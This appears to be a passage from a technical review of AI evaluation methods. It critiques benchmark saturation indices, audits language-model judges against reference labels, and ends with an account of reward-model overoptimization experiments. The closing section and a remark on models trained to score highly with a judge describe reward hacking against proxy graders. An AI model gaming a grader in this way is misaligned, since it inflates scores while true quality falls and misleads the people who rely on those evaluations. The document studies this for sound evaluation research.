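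A long flat stretch doesn't prove that a benchmark has reached its ceiling. Of the 619 curves with a plateau, 39% later rose sharply. This figure is rough because some of the curves that were flat in 2022 may have risen sharply since.

Ott and colleagues give three possible causes of a lasting plateau: the technology has stalled, researchers have lost interest in the benchmark, or the best systems have reached the ceiling. The curve looks the same in each case. Finding the ceiling would mean examining each benchmark by hand, which was impractical for thousands of them. They instead measured each improvement as a share of the total improvement on record,

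$$r_i=\frac{R_i-R_{i-1}}{M-A},$$

where $R_i$ is the $i$-th record score, $A$ is the first and $M$ is the last. These shares always add up to 1, whether the last system had solved the task or was far from solving it. Their conclusion that many benchmarks quickly approached saturation therefore depends on the shapes of the curves and not on any known ceiling.

### The saturation index

Akhtar and colleagues instead compared current scores statistically. Their saturation index needs only the number of test questions $n$ and the scores of the top five models, written as fractions. The calculation has four steps.

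1. Replace the number of questions with an effective number, $n_{\text{eff}}=\sqrt n$.
2. Estimate the standard error of the gap between the best score $s_1$ and the fifth-best score $s_5$:

$$SE_\Delta=\sqrt{\frac{s_1(1-s_1)+s_5(1-s_5)}{n_{\text{eff}}}}$$

3. Divide the gap by this standard error to get the normalised range, $R=(s_1-s_5)/SE_\Delta$.
4. Convert the range to a number between 0 and 1 with $S=\exp(-R^2)$. Identical scores give an index of 1, and a gap much larger than the noise gives an index near 0.

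On this scale, saturation is very low when the index is below 0.01, low from 0.01 to 0.3, moderate from 0.3 to 0.7, high from 0.7 to 0.9, and very high from 0.9 up.

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions and the first- and fifth-ranked models score 95% and 92%. The effective number of questions is about 32, so the standard error of the gap is 6.2 percentage points. $R$ is therefore 0.03/0.062, or 0.48, and the index is 0.79, which counts as highly saturated.

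If the calculation uses all 1,000 questions instead of the square root of that number, the standard error falls to 1.1 points and $R$ rises to 2.73. The index then drops to about 0.0006, which indicates very low saturation for the same scores.

### How much depends on the settings

The index treats a test of 1,000 questions as if it had about 32, the square root of the actual number. Akhtar and colleagues chose the square root so that the result would not depend too strongly on test size. Some discount is reasonable because questions overlap in content and scores change with the wording of the prompt, so the real uncertainty is larger than the textbook formula implies. But the discount should be estimated from data, such as repeated runs with different prompts, and there is no reason to expect a square root to fit every benchmark.

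The choice also has large effects on real benchmarks. Akhtar and colleagues published figures for five of them that make the index at full test size easy to calculate.

| Benchmark | Questions | Gap between first and fifth (points) | Published index | Index with full test size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.99 (very high) | 0.70 (high) |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 (very high) | 0.14 (low) |
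| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 (high) | 0.0002 (very low) |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 (moderate) | below 0.0001 (very low) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 (low) | below 0.0001 (very low) |

The order of the five stays the same, but every one of them changes category. Akhtar and colleagues got a similar result when they recalculated the index for all 60 of their benchmarks under other settings. The new rankings correlated with the original at 0.88 to 0.92, but only 18.3% to 48.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category. The index is fairly dependable for judging which of two benchmarks is more saturated, but much less so for counting how many are saturated, because the count depends on the categories.

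The categories also disagree with the significance test in the same paper. Under that test, the top models are statistically indistinguishable if $R$ is below 1.96, which corresponds to any index above 0.02. Nearly all the benchmarks in the "low saturation" category therefore fail to separate the first model from the fifth. Humanity's Last Exam also fails, with an $R$ of 1.23, although Akhtar and colleagues describe it as keeping strong discriminative power. It passes easily if $R is calculated with the full test size.

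The index has no term for the ceiling, so it also flags stagnation below it. LiveBench, for example, has the highest index in the table, but its best models score only about 79%, which Akhtar and colleagues interpret as stagnation. The same gap even gives a higher index in the middle of the scale, where the standard error is largest. A three-point gap gives 0.79 between 95% and 92%, but 0.94 between 55% and 52%.

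The standard error is also correct only if the two models' results are independent, but both models answer the same questions and tend to fail the same hard ones. Suppose that the models scoring 95% and 92% disagree on only 50 of the 1,000 questions, with the higher-scoring model right on 40 of them and the other right on 10. The standard error of the gap is then 0.7 points instead of 1.1. Ignoring the overlap makes a benchmark look more saturated than it is. Anyone who has both models' results on each question can correct for this, but many leaderboards publish only totals.

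The index also depends on the number of models on the leaderboard. If five equally good models take a test with independent errors, chance alone separates first place from fifth, and $R$ averages 1.64. An $R$ of 1.64 gives an index of 0.07, or low saturation, even though the models are equally good. With 30 such models, the top five score closer together and $R$ averages about 0.72, for an index of 0.60. A benchmark can therefore appear to become more saturated just because more developers have submitted results.

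### Other definitions

Some studies look beyond the top five models. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared model rankings across 56 benchmarks after excluding four in which the normalised gap between the best and the median model was below 0.05. This filter is sensible for a study of whole rankings, but it reveals little about whether a benchmark separates the best models. For example, a benchmark would easily pass if its top five models scored between 92% and 95% and its median model scored 70%.

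*Benchmark^2* (2026) defines a discriminability score that also uses all the models. It is the standard deviation of the scores divided by their mean, multiplied by the square root of the share of model pairs that differ by more than two points. A value above 0.4 indicates good differentiation, and one below 0.2 very little. Dividing by the mean favours hard benchmarks. A benchmark with an average score of 80% needs a standard deviation of at least 32 points to reach 0.4, but one with an average of 10% can reach it with 4. The two-point threshold is also the same for a test of 100 questions as for one of 10,000.

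*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) comes closer to separating saturation from stagnation. It covers 39 models and 14 benchmarks from 2019 to 2025, and its signs of saturation are a score above 90% and a vanishing spread in scores among models released around the same time. But the 90% threshold is arbitrary. A benchmark with many flawed questions might have a ceiling of 85%, while one with no flawed questions could still separate models at 97% if it had enough questions.

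### Findings from 60 benchmarks

Akhtar and colleagues started with the 190 benchmarks mentioned in 61 reports that major AI developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. They kept those that appeared in at least five reports and had usable leaderboards, then added others from highly cited papers and from searches for underrepresented types. The final sample had 60 text benchmarks. A team of 23 researchers recorded 14 properties of each one, including its age, its size and who wrote the questions.

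By the researchers' index, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation, including 14 with very high saturation. These counts use the square root of the test size and include stagnant benchmarks, so they don't show that models have mastered half of the benchmarks. The researchers then looked for properties associated with a high index.

| Property | Result | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
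| Age | The mean index was 0.51 for benchmarks up to 24 months old, 0.52 for the middle group and 0.60 for those over 60 months old | The trend is not statistically significant |
| Private test questions | No detectable difference from public ones | Only four benchmarks were private |
| Answer format | No meaningful difference between 28 closed and 31 open-ended benchmarks | Each group mixes many kinds of task |
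| Language | The 44 English-only benchmarks were saturated more often than the 16 multilingual ones | English-only benchmarks were 16 months older on average |
| Templated questions | No significant difference ($p=0.10$) | Only 14 benchmarks used templates |
| Who wrote the questions | Expert-written benchmarks were less saturated than crowdsourced ones | Crowdsourced benchmarks were older |
| Known flaws | The 40 benchmarks with documented problems were saturated more often than the other 20 | Those with problems were about 21 months older |
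| Test size | Larger tests had a lower index | Test size is part of the index |

The result for test size follows partly from how the index is calculated. If a benchmark becomes four times as large and the scores stay the same, $R^2$ doubles, and an index of 0.79 falls to 0.63. Larger tests do give more precise scores, but some association between test size and the index would appear in any collection of benchmarks, whatever their authors did to keep them useful.

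The same problem affects the regression that Akhtar and colleagues used to examine all the properties together. Age and test size had the most consistent effects, and the model explained 88% of the variation in the index. That figure measures how well the model fits these same 60 benchmarks, and the model may be less accurate at predicting the lifespan of a new one.

### The abstract and the statistics

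Akhtar and colleagues studied only four private benchmarks, too few to tell whether private tests last longer, although they write in the abstract that hiding test data "shows no protective effect". Even if none of the four had been saturated, a comparison of saturation rates would have missed the usual 5% standard. Because 31 of the 60 benchmarks were below the threshold, there would be a 6% chance of that result if privacy made no difference. The classification also seems uncertain, since an earlier version of the paper counted eight benchmarks as private.

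The abstract also describes saturation rates as "increasing as benchmarks age". The rates were 42.9% for the newest group and 54.5% for the oldest. If each group contained about 20 benchmarks, the standard error of that difference would be about 16 points, which is larger than the difference. Age may well matter, since developers have had more time to work on older tests, which were also written for weaker models, but this simple comparison includes too few benchmarks to show it.

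The claim about expert-written benchmarks has somewhat better support, because they were less saturated than crowdsourced ones of comparable age. But Akhtar and colleagues treat age as a remaining confounder and say only that expert design may help. The $p$-value of 0.0017 they report for this comparison is for the difference in the benchmarks' ages, not in their saturation. One of their examples of an expert-designed benchmark that remained unsaturated is ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. In *Claude Opus 5*, the ARC Prize Foundation (July 2026) reports a score of 97.5% on the first version of ARC-AGI.

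In their conference slides, Akhtar and colleagues go further and list private tests, open-ended formats, multilingual coverage and popularity under "Myth Busting". They attribute convergence to cumulative exposure rather than visibility. But after they controlled for age, the correlation between citations and saturation was 0.22 ($p = 0.12$). With about 60 benchmarks, the data are compatible with anything from no association to a correlation of about 0.45. The simple age trend was not statistically significant either, so the contrast between age and popularity depends on the regression.

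These problems mean that a sample of 60 benchmarks, divided into small groups of different ages, can detect only large effects, and they don't mean that the safeguards work.

### Writing benchmarks and low plateaus

Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, used the saturation index to look for tasks whose scores level off well below the maximum. The proposed explanation is that some prompts don't contain enough information to determine the right answer. Write $X$ for the prompt and $Y$ for the desired answer. The *reliability ceiling* is

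$$\frac{H(Y)-H(Y\mid X)}{H(Y)}.$$

Here $H(Y)$ is the entropy of the answer, or its uncertainty before anyone sees the prompt, and $H(Y\mid X)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The ceiling is 1 for an arithmetic problem, which determines its answer completely, and much lower for a request for a sad story, which leaves most of the story open. Majumdar divides the remaining uncertainty into a part that further information, such as a document or the user's preferences, could remove and a subjective part that no information could remove.

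To look for this pattern, Majumdar added seven writing benchmarks to the coding, maths and question-answering benchmarks in Akhtar and colleagues' data. All but one of the writing benchmarks had high saturation, and most had top scores well below the maximum. The maths benchmarks with high saturation all had nearly perfect top scores. Among the question-answering benchmarks, Natural Questions and QuAC, whose questions are more ambiguous, had scores bunched far below 100%, while SimpleQA had high scores and less saturation.

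The pattern fits the theory, but the index would tend to produce it anyway because it gives higher values to scores in the middle of the scale and to small tests. Writing benchmarks often have few prompts because long texts are expensive to judge. If a benchmark has 100 prompts and the first and fifth models score 80% and 70%, the index is 0.76, which would count as high saturation despite the ten-point gap. The standard error also assumes that each item is right or wrong, and Akhtar and colleagues warn that scores from language-model judges need a different estimate.

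The link between the theory and the scores is also weak. The reliability ceiling limits how much a model's output can reveal about a particular desired answer. A judge of creative writing, however, can give full marks to many different stories, so a model doesn't need to guess a particular one. Majumdar makes the same allowance for code, where any program that passes the tests is acceptable and the ceiling is 1. Low plateaus on writing benchmarks could just as well mean that current models share weaknesses, or that the judge rarely gives top marks. If the judge also gave excellent human stories 80%, the limit would probably be in the judge or its rubric.

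### What published scores cannot show about causes

Akhtar and colleagues suggest that scores converge because developers repeatedly optimise against a fixed test. They acknowledge that they cannot identify the mechanism from their data. Scores from a single date would look much the same under several other explanations.

Older tests may be too easy. On MATH-500, the best score in the original 2021 paper was 6.9%, while the top five models in the study scored between 98.2% and 99.2%. The rise could come from general progress or from *contamination*, meaning that test questions or close copies of them were in the training data. Akhtar and colleagues list contamination as a known issue for MATH-500, but the leaderboard cannot show how much of the rise came from it.

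The leading models may also have become more alike. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) compares their ratings on Arena, where people see two models' answers and vote for the better one. The top four developers' best models were about 97 rating points apart in the previous year's report and 22 apart in March 2026. On the usual rating formula, a 22-point lead means that voters prefer the leading model about 53% of the time. Arena ratings have no maximum, so a ceiling cannot explain this convergence. If the models really are that close in quality, many benchmarks will give them similar scores even if nothing is wrong with the benchmarks.

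Flawed questions are another possibility, as with SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark whose tests rejected some correct solutions. It is hard to know how common they are. Stanford HAI gives the proportion of invalid questions as 2% to 42% across nine benchmarks, with GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, at the top. But the chart's vertical axis is labelled "Precision@50", which normally means the share of real flaws among the 50 questions that a detection method ranks as most suspicious, so these figures probably don't describe whole benchmarks. If 42% of the answers in GSM8K were wrong, models could not reach the nearly perfect accuracy on grade-school maths that Majumdar mentions. A ceiling calculated from the 42% would probably be far too low.

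Total scores do not show which questions still separate models. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026) examined twelve models' results on each of 406 questions about Indian financial regulation. All twelve answered 143 questions correctly and none answered another five, so 148 questions (36.5%) could not separate any pair of models. One group of 134 questions, a third of the test, provided 69% of the information that distinguished pairs. A leaderboard would report 406 questions, and the saturation index would use that number. Individual results can also show whether models fail the same questions, which is the first thing to check when one suspects faulty answers.

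Developers also choose which scores to publish. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found that the developers of recent models such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 reported no scores on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, or on MATH-500. Developers may drop a benchmark because it has become too easy, or because they want to save money or avoid an unflattering comparison. Once they stop reporting, the top five on the leaderboard and the index stay the same. An old benchmark's index can then stay low even though current models would all get nearly full marks, or stay high even though a new model would be clearly ahead.

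Repeated snapshots would show when the scores converged. To find out why, researchers would need to test the same models on old and newly written questions of equal difficulty, and have experts check the questions that all the models fail.

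## Audits that compare automated graders with reference labels

Audits of automated graders supply the reference labels that leaderboards usually lack. Researchers give a grader outputs with known labels, then check whether its scores vary when the outputs differ in quality and whether the scores rank the outputs correctly.

### Judges that give nearly everything top marks

Son, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging What We Cannot Solve*, had four language models score solutions to research-level mathematics problems from 1 to 10. Each of the 70 main problems came with one solution by the mathematician who wrote the problem and nine by language models. The researchers checked the nine by hand and chose them so that four were correct and five were wrong. The two GPT-OSS judges used most of the scale. The two Qwen3 judges gave scores heavily concentrated near 10, especially the larger one,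 Qwen3-235B. The instructions reserved a 10 for a completely correct and rigorous solution, and half of the solutions were wrong, so these two judges were overrating wrong solutions.

The bunched scores still contained a lot of information. Each judge marked every solution 64 times, and Son and colleagues computed the *AUC*, the probability that a correct solution outscores a wrong one, with a tie counted as half. It was 69.5% for Qwen3-235B and 71.4% for GPT-OSS-120B, too small a difference to matter much with only 70 problems.

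Repetition probably helped. Suppose a judge gives a correct solution a 10 in 90% of runs and a wrong one a 10 in 70%, and otherwise gives an 8. If it grades each solution once, the two tie 66% of the time. If it grades each 64 times, the correct one has the higher average more than 99% of the time. A team that runs such a judge once per output would see mostly ties and might wrongly conclude that the judge can't tell the solutions apart.

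Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, measured how often judges give tied scores. They took 5,000 prompts, each with one response that GPT-4 preferred and one that it didn't, and had twelve judges rate each response separately. Strict agreement is the share of pairs in which the preferred response got the higher score, and lenient agreement also counts ties. On a 1–5 scale, Llama 3 70B had a strict agreement of 50.1% and a lenient agreement of 92.6%, so it tied 42.5% of pairs and put 7.4% in the wrong order. InternLM2.5 20B had a strict agreement of 16.9% and a lenient agreement of 85.9%, so it tied 69.0% of pairs and put 14.1% in the wrong order.

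| Judge | Scale | Right order | Tied | Wrong order | Right when not tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 1–5 | 50.1% | 42.5% | 7.4% | 87% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1–10 | 61.2% | 27.1% | 11.7% | 84% |
| Phi-4 14B | 1–5 | 29.4% | 62.2% | 8.4% | 78% |
| Phi-4 14B | 1–10 | 42.7% | 39.7% | 17.6% | 71% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 1–5 | 16.9% | 69.0% | 14.1% | 55% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 1–10 | 34.3% | 33.8% | 31.9% | 52% |

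On the shorter scale, Phi-4 and InternLM2.5 tied on a similar share of pairs, but when they did separate two responses, Phi-4 was usually right and InternLM2.5 was right little more often than chance. A judge can also tie less often without becoming more accurate. The longer scale halved InternLM2.5's ties, but with ties broken at random, its accuracy was 51% on both scales. By the same calculation, Llama 3 70B's accuracy rose from 71% to 75%.

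These judges are well behind current models. The labels came from GPT-4, so the table measures agreement with GPT-4's preferences. Splitting the results into right, tied and wrong works with any labels.

Evaluators can recover some of the lost resolution from a single run. Before a judge prints a score, it assigns a probability $p(s)$ to each possible score $s$. Girrbach and colleagues used the average $\sum_s s\,p(s)$ instead of the printed number, so an answer with a 90% probability of a 5 can score higher than one with a 60% probability, even if the judge prints a 5 for both. This and a similar method raised average accuracy on tests with pairs of responses by up to 5 percentage points.

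### Grading outputs that are known to be weaker

Son and colleagues knew how many of their solutions were wrong. A team that has only judge scores, all of them 5s, can get similar evidence by having the judge grade outputs known to be weaker. If those outputs get low scores, the judge is able to give them, and the original outputs may really have been good. If the weaker outputs also get 5s, the judge is not sensitive enough to separate them from the originals.

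In *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026) collected more than a million scores from four automated judges in 27 languages. The judges rated texts from 1 to 5, and most of the texts were human-written references, such as professional translations. Average scores were above 4.5 for question answering and for the professional translations. The researchers then used the same prompting methods to have three of the judges score real system outputs from AfroBench, a benchmark for African languages. The paper's table for this test combines translation and summarisation.

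| Judge | Mean, human references | Standard deviation | Mean, AfroBench outputs | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya Expanse 32B | 4.35 | 0.68 | 3.68 | 1.41 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 4.42 | 0.61 | 3.35 | 1.03 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 4.31 | 0.72 | 3.32 | 1.18 |

All three judges gave lower and more varied scores to the system outputs. Mehrabi and colleagues conclude that the earlier bunching of scores came from the choice of material. This is the most likely explanation, but the comparison included no human ratings of the outputs, so it doesn't show that the low scores went to the outputs that deserved them. The two sets of texts also differ in more than quality, and the table would look much the same if the judges scored machine-written text or certain languages lower regardless of quality.

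A better version would use the same prompts for both sets and vary how much weaker the outputs are, because a judge may detect an answer that ignores the question but miss one that leaves out a condition. The fictional company already has suitable answers for testing its clarity scores, since the experts rated the first release's answers lower than the third's. It could have the current judge score both sets again in random order, which would also show whether the judge scores more leniently now than it did at the first release.

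### The scale affects the scores

How much scores bunch also depends on the judge's scale. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, had GPT-5-mini answer questions from six benchmarks and then grade its own answers on thirteen scales. They changed only the scale and converted every score to a percentage of the available range. On a 0–5 scale, 78.9% of the 2,284 answers got the maximum score. Many may have deserved it. On the two benchmarks where the researchers checked scores against known answers, the AUC for telling correct answers from incorrect ones was 0.91.

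The converted averages changed with the scale even though the answers stayed the same. The table includes three of the benchmarks: Arena-Hard (difficult user requests), IFEval (following explicit instructions) and AIME (competition mathematics).

| Scale | Arena-Hard | IFEval | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 97.4 | 83.2 | 70.7 |
| 0 to 100 | 93.3 | 82.5 | 71.0 |
| −5 to 2 | 98.0 | 82.7 | 68.7 |
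| 0.3 to 0.7 | 88.3 | 77.2 | 67.8 |
| 0.74 to 1.48 | 89.9 | 77.6 | 65.7 |

If a company switched from a 0–5 to a 0–100 scale between releases, its Arena-Hard average would fall by four points. The company could not conclude from this that the assistant had become worse or that the new scale had restored some headroom, because there were no human ratings of these answers with which to check which scale is closer to their quality.

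Part of the explanation is that the judge tends to give round numbers. On a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, it gave 58.5% of the answers a 7.0, which converts to only 80%. When Kim and colleagues told the judge to give the maximum score to any fully correct or excellent response, the share of MATH-500 scores that differed by more than 10 points from those on the 0–5 scale fell from 64.8% to 3.2%. On Arena-Hard, where "excellent" is a matter of opinion, that share fell only from 97.1% to 71.6%.

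On the 0.74–1.48 scale, the judge gave the maximum score to 33.9% of English answers when the instructions were in English and to 14.3% when the instructions were in Chinese.

Changing the scale doesn't necessarily change the ranking much. Son and colleagues replaced their 1–10 instructions with a 0–7 version and with a simple correct-or-incorrect version. For the two GPT-OSS judges, the rankings from any two versions had a Spearman correlation above 0.9 after averaging over 64 runs. The share of top scores is therefore a useful warning sign only while the scale, the instructions and the judge stay the same.

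### Correlation within a prompt

An audit that reports one correlation over all outputs can greatly overstate how well a judge chooses between answers. Landesberg (2026) demonstrates this in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, using 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena (the voting site now called Arena), each with four answers from Llama models of similar quality. GPT-5 scored every answer from 0 to 100. The reference labels are scores between 0 and 1 that came with the data, which Landesberg takes as given.

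The correlation over all 20,000 answers was 0.47. Many teams would consider that good enough to start using the judge to pick the best answer to each prompt. To find out how well this works, Landesberg calculated the *recovery rate*:

$$\text{recovery}=\frac{\text{average label of the judge's choices}-\text{average label of random choices}}{\text{average label of the best answers}-\text{average label of random choices}}$$

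The recovery rate is 0% for a judge that chooses at random and 100% for one that always picks the best answer. GPT-5's rate was 21.0%. It picked the best of four answers for 31.6% of the prompts, compared with about a quarter expected from random choice.

The within-prompt correlation was only 0.27. The overall figure also counts agreement about which prompts get lower scores, and that is no help in choosing between answers to the same prompt. Let $b_S$ and $b_O$ be the shares of the variance in the judge's scores and in the labels that lie between prompts, and let $w_S$ and $w_O$ be the shares within prompts. Then

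$$r=\sqrt{b_S\,b_O}\;r_{\text{between}}+\sqrt{w_S\,w_O}\;r_{\text{within}}.$$

In this audit, 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the labels lay between prompts. The second term is therefore $\sqrt{0.26\times0.19}\times0.27$, or about 0.06. The other 0.41 comes from agreement about which prompts have higher average scores. Replacing each of the judge's scores with its average for that prompt would make the judge useless for choosing among answers to the same prompt, but by the same formula the overall correlation would be about 0.48, no lower than before.

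The fictional company has the same problem with its accuracy correlations, because it computes each one from a single release's answers to 50 different questions. It can't tell from one release how much of the agreement comes from differences between the questions. But it has three answers to each question, one per release, and could compare those.

In the normal model of best-of-n selection, the gain in quality is the within-prompt correlation $r$ times the gain in score, so the recovery rate should equal $r$. Landesberg's results for five other judges, on a sample of 500 of the prompts, are close to this prediction.

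| Judge | Correlation over all answers | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

The rule is only approximate. In two other tests, where GPT-5.2 supplied the labels, the within-prompt correlation was 0.29 and the recovery rate was about 2%. One of these tests had only 24 prompts. Landesberg suggests that choosing among four answers becomes worthwhile at a within-prompt correlation of 0.4, but only for settings like this one.

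The gap between the two correlations should shrink when prompts differ less, and it did on a set of 512 mathematics problems with 32 answers each. The labels recorded whether each answer was correct, and only 30% of their variance was between problems. The overall correlation was 0.38, the within-prompt correlation was 0.30, and the recovery rate was 30%. This also shows that the gap doesn't depend on the unexplained labels in the main data.

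The choice of answers to include has an even larger effect. Landesberg's data contained a fifth answer to each prompt, which a model had deliberately made unhelpful. Adding these answers raised the overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 and the recovery rate from 21.0% to 67.2%. When the judge gave different scores to a normal answer and an unhelpful one, it scored the right one higher 98.2% of the time. For two normal answers, the figure was still 67.6%. This judge would easily pass a weaker-output test that used only terrible answers, so the outputs in such a test need to be about as close in quality as those the judge will compare in use.

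### Asking the judge to compare two answers

Ties account for much of the low recovery rate. GPT-5 could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values. It gave identical scores to about 67% of the pairs of answers to the same prompt, and almost every prompt had a tie for first place. If four answers have labels of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68 and the judge gives them all the same score, picking one at random yields an expected label of 0.74.

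To find out whether the judge could do better, Landesberg showed it 7,000 pairs of answers and asked whether A was better, B was better, or they were tied. The table compares these verdicts with those implied by the judge's separate scores for the same pairs.

| Method | Tied | Right when not tied | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate scores | 59.8% | 75.2% | 21.1% |
| Side-by-side comparison | 3.9% | 81.1% | 61.2% |

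In 3,662 of the pairs, GPT-5's separate scores were tied but the labels were not. The judge now chose one of the answers in 97.9% of these pairs and was right 78.5% of the time, so it could detect many differences that its separate scores did not show. Its accuracy rose from 66.3% for pairs with a small difference in quality to 94.1% for those with a large one.

The 7,000 pairs included 500 easy ones in which one answer was deliberately unhelpful. These pairs raise both methods' accuracy, but they can't explain the improvement, because even if both methods got all 500 right, accuracy on the other 6,500 would still rise from roughly 57% to 79%, counting each tie as half right.

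The larger limitation is that these were choices between two answers. With four answers, a judge has to make six comparisons per prompt, and someone has to combine the results. When Landesberg tested this, side-by-side comparison did worse than scoring each answer separately and used more than twice as many tokens. The recovery rate fell from 26.2% to 12.3% for GPT-4.1-mini on 100 prompts, and from 79.8% to 68.6% for GPT-5 on 40 prompts.

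That last test is hard to reconcile with the main audit. GPT-5's separate scores had a recovery rate of 79.8% in the test but 21.0% on the audit's 5,000 prompts. The audit's margin of error would be about 25 points if scaled to a sample of 40, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the gap. The two probably used different kinds of answers or labels. Another analysis of four answers favoured comparisons, which had a recovery rate of 51.3% against 20.7% for separate scores, but almost none of its prompts had all six pairwise comparisons. The evidence for side-by-side judging is therefore good for two answers but contradictory for four.

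It is also unclear how much of the problem comes from rounding. Landesberg rounded the separate scores to 20 levels, found no change in the recovery rate, and concluded that coarse scores did not fully explain the problem. But the judge was already using only about 20 values, so the rounding changed almost nothing. A more informative test averaged five scores for each answer on 500 prompts. Averaging cut the share of prompts with a tie for first place from 99% to 29%, but raised accuracy only from 48.4% to 51.4%. Breaking ties by averaging added much less information than direct comparison did.

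### Averages over whole systems

A team that only wants to know which of two systems is better doesn't need a judge that can rank individual answers. Machine translation has the longest record of audits at both the system and answer levels, because researchers have compared automatic metrics with human ratings every year at WMT, the Conference on Machine Translation.

Agreement on single translations can be weak. Mehrabi and colleagues compared their four judges with human ratings of 12,565 translations involving African languages and found Spearman correlations between 0.22 and 0.46, depending on the judge and the prompting method. These correlations may overstate the agreement on single translations, because they seem to combine all the languages. Language accounted for about a third of the variance in the judges' translation scores, so some of the agreement may be about which languages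 have worse translations, which would be the same effect as Landesberg's agreement about prompts.

Averaging removes most of the random error. If a judge's error on one translation has a standard deviation of 30 points on a 100-point scale, the error in a system's average score over 1,000 translations has a standard deviation of about 0.95 points. When the systems' true averages have a standard deviation of 5 points, the system-level correlation is 0.98. Among a few leading systems whose true averages have a standard deviation of only 0.5 points, the same judge's correlation is 0.47, again because of range restriction, this time across systems.

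Earlier work had found that correlations between metrics and human ratings fell, sometimes below zero, when only the best systems were included. *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) examined this problem in the WMT results and found similar instability in small groups of systems at other levels of quality, which suggests that the small number of systems was a large part of the cause. In a group of four systems whose scores are normally distributed and unrelated to quality, every correlation between −1 and 1 is equally likely, so chance alone will produce a correlation above 0.8 or below −0.8 in about one group in five.

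They also showed that one unusually bad system can make a metric look reliable. If a metric is uncorrelated with human ratings across ten systems, adding an eleventh that is five standard deviations worse on both raises the correlation from 0 to 0.69, even though the metric is still unrelated to the ratings of the original ten. A better test is how often the metric and the human raters rank two systems in the same order, and WMT's organisers have since adopted measures of this kind.

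More recent results confirm that system-level and segment-level grading need separate audits. In the 2025 WMT evaluation task, large language models ranked whole systems well, but older metrics that compare a translation with a human reference did better on individual segments. A company could reasonably use a large language model to choose between two releases of a system without trusting it to choose between two drafts of an answer.

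### Label errors and changes over time

All of these comparisons assume that the reference labels are right. If the labels contain random errors unrelated to the judge's, the measured correlation is the judge's true correlation with the target multiplied by the labels' correlation with it. If the labels' correlation with the target is 0.8, a perfect judge would have a measured correlation of 0.8, and a judge with a true correlation of 0.70 would have a measured correlation of 0.56. If the experts then become less careful and their labels' correlation with the target drops to 0.6, the second judge's measured correlation will fall to 0.42 even though the judge hasn't changed.

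Shared errors have the opposite effect. If the judge's scores and the labels both consist of equal parts quality and length, and length is unrelated to quality, the judge has a correlation of 1 with the labels, but both have a correlation of only 0.71 with quality. This is a particular risk when a language model supplies the labels, as in the study by Girrbach and colleagues. It may also affect Landesberg's comparison of five judges. GPT-5.2's correlation of 0.87 could mean that it is by far the best judge, or that it shares preferences with the person or model that produced the labels. A second set of labels from an independent source would help distinguish these explanations.

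An audit also applies only to one version of the judge and one set of outputs. Landesberg's main audit used an August 2025 version of GPT-5 to judge answers from Llama models. It can't show how well the same judge would rank answers from a newer model, or from a model trained to get high scores from that judge.

Two audits at different times can reveal a change only if they use comparable outputs. If the second audit left out the deliberately bad answers, Landesberg's overall correlation would drop by 0.35 even if the judge had not changed.

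## Training experiments that record proxy and true reward together

In these training experiments, researchers keep the prompts and the grader fixed, increase the optimisation pressure, and measure both the proxy score and the true reward throughout. This avoids much of the difficulty of comparing audits from different dates.

### A large model in place of human raters

Most of this work follows the design of *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Human ratings at every stage would have cost too much, so the researchers used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the true standard and called its score the gold reward. They used this gold model to label the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised a language model against one of the proxies,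 by best-of-n selection or reinforcement learning, and scored the results with both that proxy and the gold model.

They measured how far the optimised model had moved by $d=\sqrt{KL}$, where KL is the divergence from the starting model. For best-of-n, the KL is $\log n-(n-1)/n$, so the best of 1,000 lies at a distance of 2.4 and the best of 60,000 at 3.2. If the starting model's average gold reward is set to zero, these formulas fit the curves:

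$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between methods and between proxies. In the best-of-n formula, $\alpha$ is the rate at which the gold reward rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how quickly the losses build up. The gold reward peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance. With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.2$, for example, it peaks at 1.25 at a distance of 2.5, or about 1,400 draws, which is half of what it would be there if $\beta$ were zero. In the reinforcement learning formula, the loss per unit of distance grows only with the logarithm of the distance, so the curve bends more gently. That formula can't be right very close to zero distance, where its slope becomes infinite.

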